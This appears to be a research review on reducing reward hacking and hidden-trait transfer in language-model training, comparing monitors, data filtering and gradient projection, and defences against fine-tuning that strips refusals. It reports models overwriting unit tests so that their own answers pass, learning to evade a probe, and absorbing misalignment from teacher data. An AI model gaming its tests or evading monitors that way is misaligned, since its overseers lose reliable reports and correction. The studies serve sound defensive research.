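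An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) isolates part of the mechanism. Wu and Tang trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole. Both models first rewrote the tests with checks that their own solutions failed. They then went back to honest attempts for a while, and from about step 25 they returned to hacking, this time with tests that always passed. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 in a batch of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

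That limit affects correct answers the same way a monitor with many false positives would, but it doesn't affect the hacks. The result supports the idea that losing honest successes is enough to cause hacking. But Wu and Tang did not filter out any hacks, so the experiment cannot show how many false positives a filter can tolerate when it also removes most of the hacks.

### Ten seeds and weaker monitors

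The later study doubled the training to 400 steps. Its monitors also relied on less information about the hack, closer to what a developer would have before knowing what the hack looks like. The new probe was trained on general datasets on deception and flattery, and caught 51% of hacks in a test before the 400-step run. The new judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% using instructions that described reward hacking without mentioning the loophole.

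With either monitor, a penalty of 3 failed to prevent hacking in most runs. The probe penalty had stopped hacking completely in December, probably in large part because that probe was trained on the same hack it had to detect. A probe trained that way also suppressed hacking in the later study. Monitors with randomly flipped labels did at least as well as the realistic probe and judge, even when the realistic monitors were more accurate before training.

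Wu and Tang's results with a general judge are somewhat better. They penalised whatever Claude Haiku 4.5 considered an exploit, and hacking fell from 99.9% to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Capability only partly recovered, with Phi-4-mini solving 8.1% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% with no intervention and 15.2% after training without the loophole. Their own method does better. It cuts an answer's reward by a proportion that depends on how strongly the model's activations resemble those for taking a shortcut. With this method, Phi-4-mini hacked 24.9% of the time and solved 12.0% of the problems. Subtracting a fixed amount based on the same score did much worse, with 64.8% hacking and 4.2% of problems solved. Wu and Tang explain that a fixed cut penalises failures as heavily as answers with high rewards, which are the ones a proportional cut mostly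 affects.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also varied how strongly the monitor intervenes, measured as the average size of the penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the rest of the reward. Stronger intervention was associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65), and penalties that were too small or too rare did not reduce it. But under a graded penalty at twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

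Screening made the model less likely to learn new ways of evading the probe, but it still let through kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

Even with perfect labels, screening failed in four of the ten seeds. It had looked nearly safe in December, at 0.9%, but if the true failure rate is 40%, all three December seeds would avoid failure about 22% of the time. The December runs were also half as long, and attempts to overwrite the tests were already increasing during them.

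Screening with the labels removed every hack, which the study defines as an answer that overwrites the tests and fails the real ones. It kept answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. These receive the full reward of 3.5, so training reinforces everything in them, including the overwriting. Once the model habitually overwrites the tests, any wrong solution that passes the model's own tests becomes a hack. Discarding these hacks does not discourage the overwriting, whereas penalizing each one does.

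One remedy is to screen more broadly, so that the filter catches the attempts as well. Wong, Engels and Nanda recommend screening rather than penalties when the monitor is a probe, with a threshold low enough to catch most hacks even if this produces many false positives. A second environment suggests that a filter can work even when it makes many mistakes. In this environment, the model answers medical questions and gets half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The probe caught 75% of such answers in a test before training and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Screening with it, on an easier set of questions, cut hacking by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points.

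The same recipe worked less well in a third environment, where the model writes short biographies and earns extra reward for including more facts, so it learns to invent them. Hacking fell by only 9 points, and a penalty would have done slightly better than screening. The probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, so a filter built on it was unlikely to work well.

### Easier problems

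If models hack because they rarely earn reward honestly, easier problems should reduce hacking. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a hack that earns the same reward gets a smaller advantage when more of the other answers are correct. In a group of 16 answers with two hacks and no correct answers, each hack has an advantage of 2.65. That falls to 1.48 with three correct answers, about as many as Qwen3-4B gets on an average problem in the original set, and to 0.77 with eight.

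The result is similar with a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3. A hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s, minus 0.3 for mistaken penalties, where s is the probability that the model solves the problem. The two are equal at s = 0.2, so hacking earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, even if honest attempts earn more on average.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compared three training sets of equal size but different difficulty, on which the untrained model scored 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and models trained on it solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Easier problems also reduced hacking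 in the monitored runs. Doubling the training to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so the easier set had not just delayed hacking past the end of the run.

The effect depends on the model. Wu and Tang replaced their medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly to the end of training, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking.

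Wong, Engels and Nanda recommend either easier datasets or curriculum learning, in which the order of the problems is planned, often from easy to hard. However, postponing hard problems can have the opposite effect from removing them. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode loopholes, mostly the same one, and recorded when hacks first made up half of a model's answers. This happened earlier with the easy problems first than under many other orders. They attribute this to the hard problems coming together at the end, where correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks. Orders that they designed by hand and picked with a simulator of the training process delayed the halfway point by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

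Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start sooner. Qwen3-4B initially hacks or attempts to hack in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 1.4% chance of containing at least one such answer, and a group of 64 has a 5.6% chance. Larger groups are a usual remedy for prompts that produce no gradient, but they also give the model more chances to find the loophole.

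## Behaviour that survives perfect filtering

When Wong, Engels and Nanda screened samples with perfect labels, a 0.9% hacking rate remained, which a broader label might have prevented. Researchers found a harder problem in two experiments from 2025. They removed every sample that showed the unwanted behaviour, but the model still learned it from the remaining samples.

### Honest answers to a prompt that asks for hacks

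In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with one incorrect test case among its tests. One such test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model could pass it only by writing a special case, which counted as a hack. When they instructed the model in the system prompt to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it hacked in 28% of its answers.

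They sampled ten answers per problem, picked honest ones, and used a judge model to discard any remaining hacks. They then caught two or three more by hand and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest answers that were left. Hacking fell when the training examples kept the prompt that encouraged it. But when they deleted the prompt, so that the model learned to give the same answers without it, hacking on new problems of the same kind rose significantly above the baseline.

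The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on hacks with the prompt kept. One commenter objected to this comparison because training on hacks with the prompt kept may mostly teach the model to follow the prompt.

The model probably learns the behaviour from the reasoning before each answer. It mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered a special case but then wrote the correct solution. Without the prompt, nothing in the example explains this attention to the tests, so training makes it a habit.

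The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. A signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up would not have had this effect on the other models, so Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the readable reasoning explains at least part of the effect.

The filter was therefore perfect only for final answers. A monitor that also checked the reasoning could discard every trace that mentions the tests, but this would remove half the data. Azarbal predicted that halving such mentions would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The post does not report that experiment, or one that trains on the answers without the reasoning. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

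### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in data with no visible link to the behaviour. They used a system prompt to give a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the output; according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter alone removed 23 to 38% of it. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student now also tended to name owls when asked about its favourite animal. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

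Others have reproduced the effect, though its size varies widely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such numbers. Its rate of naming owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 29.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the owl rate rose from 1.0% to 17.8% on average, but the rates for four other animals and for misaligned answers barely changed. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found transfer through eight other kinds of data, including lists of minerals and news summaries. Their controls were students of a neutral teacher. Through the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

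The feature of the numbers that transmits the preference seems to depend on the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect in the original experiment. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number with a random one, matching only how often the teacher began a response with each number. This kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

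Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. Liu and colleagues tried to increase such transfer by choosing the sequences from each teacher's output that had the strongest signal for the student. A Qwen student of a Qwen teacher then gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, while Qwen students of Llama and Gemma teachers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

A preference can sometimes pass from teacher to student even when they don't share a starting model. Tang and colleagues compared Pythia models that differ only in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs showed a stronger preference than any control run, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, only 19% of runs did, and the median gain was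 0.8 points, although one run gained 61.1.

### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the starting model matters. It assumes that teacher and student begin with the same parameters and that the teacher then changes by a small step d, which gives it the trait. If the student takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs, that step never points away from d and normally points partly along d, whatever inputs the two models receive.

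For a squared-error loss, the reason is short. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, so the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its dot product with d is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

This product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs. If d was a gradient step that lowered some loss, such as one that penalises not preferring owls, the student's step tends to lower that loss too. With a different starting model, the outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to d, and the student has its own matrix in place of J. The product is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

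The theorem covers one step of imitating all of the teacher's output, but a filter keeps only part of that output. In principle, dropping the right samples could stop or even reverse the transfer. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by how much more likely the model is to produce it under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. Individual sequences can have negative scores, even though the average over unfiltered teacher output cannot be negative.

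They sorted a misaligned teacher's number sequences into six equal groups by this score and trained one Qwen student on each. The students trained on the three highest-scoring groups gave misaligned answers 33 to 41% of the time, and the student trained on the lowest-scoring group gave none. So filtering can work even on numbers, if the score measures the hidden signal. But computing the score requires a prompt that expresses the trait, so the developer has to know what to look for.

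### How small components add up

Suppose 10,000 clean samples each push the model along the unwanted direction by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The effect is almost impossible to see in a single sample, which pushes in that direction only 51% of the time. But the total push is about 300, with a standard deviation of only 100, because the average total grows in proportion to the number of samples while its standard deviation grows with the square root of that number.

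In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small image network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then learned to match only the other three outputs, on images of pure noise. It still recognised 55.3% of digits, where guessing would give about 10%. The cosine between the student's training gradient and the gradient for recognising digits averaged only 0.0075 but was positive in 78% of steps, so most steps pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits.

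In language models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 between a sample's score and its immediate effect on the trait. After 200 steps of training on samples grouped by score, the correlation between score and accumulated drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase occurs because the later figures compare ten group averages, and averaging reduces noise.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the push has a stable direction. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Preferences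 for four animals whose vectors could not steer the model, including giraffes and frogs, did not transfer. However, these vectors are directions in activation space, and gradient projection needs a direction in parameter space.

Researchers disagree about when this transfer happens. Blank and colleagues found none with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none with plain gradient descent in place of Adam. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that transfer is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and often disappears when the test context differs from the training context. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, in a 160-million-parameter model. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, but most of the evidence for strong transfer comes from experiments that used it.

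### When rewarding correct answers strengthens hacks

Honest answers can also strengthen hacks in reinforcement learning, if the two share features. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model training with an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and q the share of hacks among accepted answers. Let G, H and N be the gradients that raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. With exact gradients and very small steps, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

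p(1 − p) [(H − G)·(G − N) + q|H − G|²]

The term with q, called "hack bias", comes from rewarding the hacks themselves. The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

This verifier rewards hacks, so it is not a perfect filter. But as q approaches zero, the reward gradient comes almost entirely from correct answers, so the hack bias vanishes while the leakage remains. In that limit, hacks become more likely whenever H·G is positive, and they become more likely relative to correct answers if H·G is greater than |G|².

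For example, let G be (1, 0), where the first number stands for close attention to the tests. If H is (0.5, 2), rewarding correct answers makes hacks more likely too, but correct answers grow faster. If H is (1.5, 2), hacks grow faster. Projecting out G's component along H would stop the growth of hacks, at least for a small step. It would keep 94% of the progress on correct answers in the first case and 64% in the second, so projection loses more progress when hacks depend more on shared features.

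Moya and colleagues tested a case where the verifier rewards hacks. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. At the end of GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This confirms that hacks can become the dominant behaviour when they earn reward, but it does not isolate the leakage.

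They also prove that it is impossible to tell from the verifier's records alone which accepted answers are wrong, so a correction needs other information. Theirs audits accepted answers by checking them against the truth. It computes the direction that makes the audited hacks less likely, removes that direction's component along the reward gradient, and adds the result to the update. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of answers were correct, and when a quarter were audited, 95.2% were correct. The method projects the penalty and leaves the reward gradient unchanged, so it pushes against hacking as well as blocking its growth.

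### Whether projection would do better

If nearly every clean sample pushes the model slightly toward the unwanted behaviour, projection has an advantage over discarding, because it can remove that part of each gradient and keep the samples. This requires a direction for the unwanted behaviour that the developer can estimate and that stays accurate during training.

Kitkana and Arora tested projection with the best possible estimate of the digit gradient, recomputing it from labelled digits throughout training. Whenever the student's gradient had a positive component along the digit gradient, they subtracted that component. Digit recognition fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, and the student learned its own task just as well. At a cosine of 0.0075, the projection removes only about 0.006% of the gradient's squared length, so a tiny component can produce almost all of the unwanted learning. But they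 left the gradient unchanged when it pointed the other way, so the method also mildly penalises digit learning, and the student's loss on digits rose during training.

Liu and colleagues tried projection on language models. They built a measure of the trait from prompts that express it and used its current gradient to correct each update. They also tested a penalty that applies only when the same measure drifts outside a narrow band. The table gives the percentage of answers that name the animal for the four cases where ordinary fine-tuning clearly raised that percentage.

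| Model and animal | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Drift penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| Qwen, tiger | 7.9 | 22.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 26.6 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.59 | 1.5 |

Both methods worked, and neither was consistently better. With the penalty, Qwen lost almost no accuracy on the number task, but Llama lost about 4 percentage points. For projection, Liu and colleagues report a loss of 3.45 points in one Llama case. The penalty also cut misaligned answers in Qwen from 29.55% to 6.45%. Keeping all of the model's outputs close to the original could bring that rate lower, but it reduced accuracy by about 12 points, which suggests that knowing the direction helps a lot.

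Liminal training, which does not need the direction, gave mixed results. It keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's at first, then gradually relaxes the constraint. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it suppressed traits while preserving much of the improvement on mathematics problems, and did so more consistently than paraphrasing the data or freezing layers. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it reduced recognition only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

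Egan and colleagues tried to find the direction without knowing the trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for a change that appeared to about the same degree in every update, since skills should vary more between datasets. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and subtracted the component along it from the finished LoRA update for a tenth. In every case they tested, they could remove the animal preference without harming task performance by subtracting some fraction of that component, up to all of it.

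Choosing how much of the component to subtract still required testing the model for a preference for the specific animal. A developer can find out which animal to test for by subtracting several times the full component, which makes the model name the animal even in answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting only somewhat more than the full component also brought the preference back and sharply reduced task performance, so the method leaves little room for subtracting too much.

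The calculation always produces a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait. It also relies on the trait affecting every dataset in a similar way. Egan and colleagues used the same system prompt for all their datasets, and they leave open whether the method would find a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor.

Azarbal and colleagues did not test projection. One could estimate a direction to project out of their gradients by comparing gradients from answers written with and without the prompt that encouraged hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning may have no such prompt, and the developer would then have to separate reasoning about cheating from the legitimate reasoning about tests that a programmer needs.

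## Fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples

Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data. A few harmful examples in that data can undo the safety training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 4% to 98%.

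A provider can filter out the harmful examples or project the gradient so that it no longer weakens refusals. The main projection study has no filtering baseline, and the filtering studies do not test gradient projection.

Filtering suits this problem better than it suits reward hacking. A program that cheats may still contain sound code, but a harmful answer in a set of dialogue summaries contains nothing about summarising. A perfect filter would therefore remove nothing useful for the customer's task, and projection can do better only because real filters miss harmful examples and discard good ones.

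### SafeGrad

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for a provider that has 100 trusted safety examples (harmful prompts with safe answers) and a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the user gradient u from a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient a from a batch of trusted examples. Moving along a reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how much the current model's predictions differ from the original model's.
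3. If u·a is negative, subtract u's component along a. Otherwise leave u unchanged.
4. Update the model with u + ρa, where ρ is a fixed weight, normally 1.

So SafeGrad does more than projection, because step 4 also trains the model on the safety examples.

The usual safety loss rewards only the exact words of a given refusal. The KL loss compares the probabilities of all possible next words, so the model learns more from each example. With projection and only ten trusted examples, 31.5% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe under the usual loss, compared with 4.6% under the KL loss. Projection therefore gives little protection when the safety gradient is unreliable.

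The cosine between the two gradients fell from 0.02 to −0.16 as the share of harmful data rose. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine was −0.05, at which projection removes only 0.25% of the user gradient's squared length.

In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples. Between 5% and 25% were harmful, and the rest came from SST2, a task of judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a safety classifier to count the unsafe answers. On average, 49.4% of answers were unsafe after plain fine-tuning and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Accuracy on SST2 was 94.3% after plain fine-tuning and 93.7% after SafeGrad.

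The best of the four other defences, which leaves out the safety system prompt during fine-tuning and restores it afterwards, averaged 11.7% unsafe answers. Another, SafeInstr, mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. It did as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, with 3.1% unsafe answers. When 25% was harmful, its rate rose to 37.5%, compared with 4.2% for SafeGrad.

### How much of the effect comes from projection

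The results at a harmful share of 20% come closest to separating projection from the added safety training.

| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Film-review accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad with the usual safety loss | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad with the KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 |

Mixing in safety examples (SafeInstr) lowers the rate by 21 points. SafeGrad with the usual loss lowers it by another 21, and switching to the KL loss lowers it by 7 more. The second drop of 21 points may not come from projection alone, because SafeInstr and SafeGrad also differ in how much weight they give to safety. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 others, so they make up about an eleventh of the training data, while SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step. Running SafeGrad's safety loss without projection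 would have separated the two effects, but Yi and colleagues did not do this.

Like PCGrad, SafeGrad amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step. When the gradients conflict, its update equals

u + (ρ + c)a, where c = |cos φ| · |u| / |a|

and φ is the angle between u and a. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, the weight of the safety loss rises only from 1 to 1.05, which would hardly matter. If the user gradient is 100 times as long, the weight rises to 6. Such a large difference in length is plausible early in training, because the KL loss and its gradient are exactly zero until the model starts to move away from the original.

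Yi and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.5 to 100. Larger values reduced unsafe answers from 4.4% to as little as 3.4%, but lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. At the largest values, the fixed weight probably outweighs anything projection adds, so those runs are close to an ordinary weighted sum. This suggests that a large fixed weight might protect the model about as well as projection, while lowering accuracy by about one point. Projection's advantage may be that it raises the weight only when the data requires it, so the provider does not have to guess the share of harmful data in advance.

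### The same signal as a filter

GradShield uses almost the same signal as SafeGrad to discard whole examples. Hu and colleagues compute each example's gradient once, before fine-tuning, and take its dot product with the gradient of a safety measure. This measure is how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful prompt with "I", as in a refusal, than with "Sure". They found that a single harmful prompt was enough for the measure. GradShield discards the examples that would lower it most, setting the cutoff from the distribution of scores.

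GradShield cut compliance with harmful requests from 98% to 1% on the mixture of summaries and harmful answers, and the quality of the summaries did not change. Llama Guard, a content filter, did nearly as well, cutting compliance to 7%. It did much worse on 100 examples that weaken safety by changing the model's identity but contain nothing openly harmful. Compliance on these was 75% without a defence, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

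GradShield works less well when harmful examples are common. After one round of filtering, compliance was 26% when half the dataset was harmful and 95% when 90% of it was. A second round reduced compliance to 1% and 25% respectively, but the provider must fine-tune the model again and test its safety in each round. The method also depends on a reliable safety test, so it does not cover backdoors that the test would miss.

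Hu and colleagues compared GradShield with a form of projection, Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto a subspace associated with safety once, after training. It barely helped, leaving 99% compliance on the openly harmful data and 62% on the identity data. However, SafeGrad recomputes its direction at every training step, so Safe LoRA's poor result is only weak evidence about SafeGrad.

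The two papers' results also can't be compared through SafeInstr, which both include. With about a tenth of the data harmful, SafeInstr left 16.7% of answers unsafe in Yi and colleagues' experiment and compliance at 93% in Hu and colleagues'. The two teams used different models and different harmful data, and Hu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high.

### Keeping examples with moderate gradients

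Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when none of the data is harmful. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the examples responsible without using any safety data. They suspected the examples with the largest gradients, whose target answers are very different from the model's own.

Their method first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. It then measures the length of each remaining example's gradient and trains on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that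 succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Random selection | O-LoRA | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

O-LoRA trains each new task in a low-rank subspace perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing filtering with projection during training, but O-LoRA protects earlier fine-tuning tasks and doesn't use a safety direction. Its results also varied widely between stages, so its small deficit on Qwen3-4B is weak evidence that it performs worse.

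The averages don't show that models learned less from some tasks when trained with moderate gradients. Right after training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 69.9% of the problems with moderate gradients, 76.6% with plain fine-tuning and 77.2% with O-LoRA. Two tasks later, the scores were 61.8%, 40.4% and 52.9% respectively, because the models trained with the other two methods forgot more. On the medical questions, plain fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score by 3.9 points, random selection by 3.1 and moderate gradients by only 0.4. The other two models also gained less on this task with moderate gradients than with plain fine-tuning. Some of the method's apparent resistance to forgetting may therefore come from learning less in the first place.

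Which examples the method drops also matters. In the general-instruction data, answers in the examples with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in those with moderate gradients, and 44% of the largest-gradient examples were classification or closed questions. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias toward long answers, which makes short ones produce large gradients. A customer who wants short answers could lose many of the examples that teach the model to give them, which is a form of signal starvation.

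Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. The best setting lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that the content of the harmful examples matters as well as the size of their gradients. But standard clipping shrinks the gradient of the whole batch, so an example with a very large gradient still dominates the batch's direction. Shrinking each example's gradient separately would test their conclusion better.

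### Tracing a harmful behaviour to preference pairs

The developers of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Afterwards, the model complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this accidental behaviour to test whether a probe could find the pairs that caused it.

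The probe compares directions in the model's activations. For 150 harmful prompts, the researchers ran the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model and averaged the difference in activations. They computed the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the average from the harmful prompts. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

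Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Scores for mathematics and instruction following did not noticeably change, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than random removal, a judge model that scored toxicity, and LESS, a method that ranks examples by their gradients. The judge model and LESS did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few thousand pairs.

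Keeping the 30,000 pairs but swapping their labels, so that the refusal became the accepted answer, reduced the behaviour by 78%. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so this method is closer to a penalty than to filtering. It also reverses anything else the pair would have taught, such as following instructions or writing clearly. This may be why mathematics scores fell slightly, and fell further as more pairs were swapped.

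Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. The most effective method was to drop every pair that included an answer from any of the four models most responsible for the unwanted behaviour. This reduced the behaviour by 84% without significantly changing performance in mathematics. However, if the 20 models contributed equally, it would remove about 37% of the pairs, so it is much less selective.

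Goodfire did not test projection. There might be more for projection to preserve in this dataset than in the customer's data, because a harmful pair can also teach style or instruction following. The closest follow-up, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), compares filtering with three methods that keep the data but do not project gradients. The researchers rewrote 5% of a training set to give Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Filtering, which here meant removing individual tokens, was less reliable for broad traits than changing the reward, steering the model's activations during training, or adding a prompt that accounts for the trait.

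Even the methods that keep the data have limits. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that these methods repaired the loss of safety caused by a preference dataset while keeping the improvement in general performance. But they only partly removed two other side effects, invented web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

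Refusal may be unusually easy to protect by filtering. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours that resulted. They ranked the examples using judges, probes, activations and gradients, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

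One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the behaviour less common. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out.

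Refusal was the exception, as training on coding problems did not produce it. Removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced refusal, and adding such examples to the coding data brought it back. This fits Goodfire's success with harmful compliance, but results on refusal may not carry over to other behaviours. Where nearly all the data brings out a behaviour, projection might work better than removing examples, as it did with preferences hidden in numbers, but Rosser and Lee did not test projection.

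Results differ on whether a judge model or a gradient method is better at finding the examples to discard. In Rosser and Lee's control test, where half of the data was risky financial advice, a judge model caught 97% of the bad examples and their gradient method caught 71%. A judge does worse when the examples look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed a fifth of Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 mostly ordinary examples, choosing those whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. A standard attack then succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% after a judge chose what to remove.

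### What the capability tests can detect

The film reviews in the main SafeGrad test are too easy to show much loss of capability. Average accuracy ranged only from 93.4% to 94.3% across all six methods. SafeGrad scored 0.6 points lower than plain fine-tuning, a difference of about five sentences in a test of 872.

The dialogue summary task has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were harmful and only 100 were summaries. Its summary score rose from 0.34 to 0.51, almost the same as the 0.52 it reached with 900 summaries. A filter could therefore discard most of the good examples with little effect on the score.

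SafeGrad did well on mathematics, which looks like a harder test, with 66.2% of GSM8K problems solved compared with 60.0% after plain fine-tuning. But fine-tuning does not always improve accuracy in mathematics. The table gives Hu and colleagues' accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 harmful examples added to each task's data.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | GradShield |
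|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 75 | 92 | 91 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 86 | 83 | 87 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 87 | 97 | 94 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 74 | 81 | 79 |

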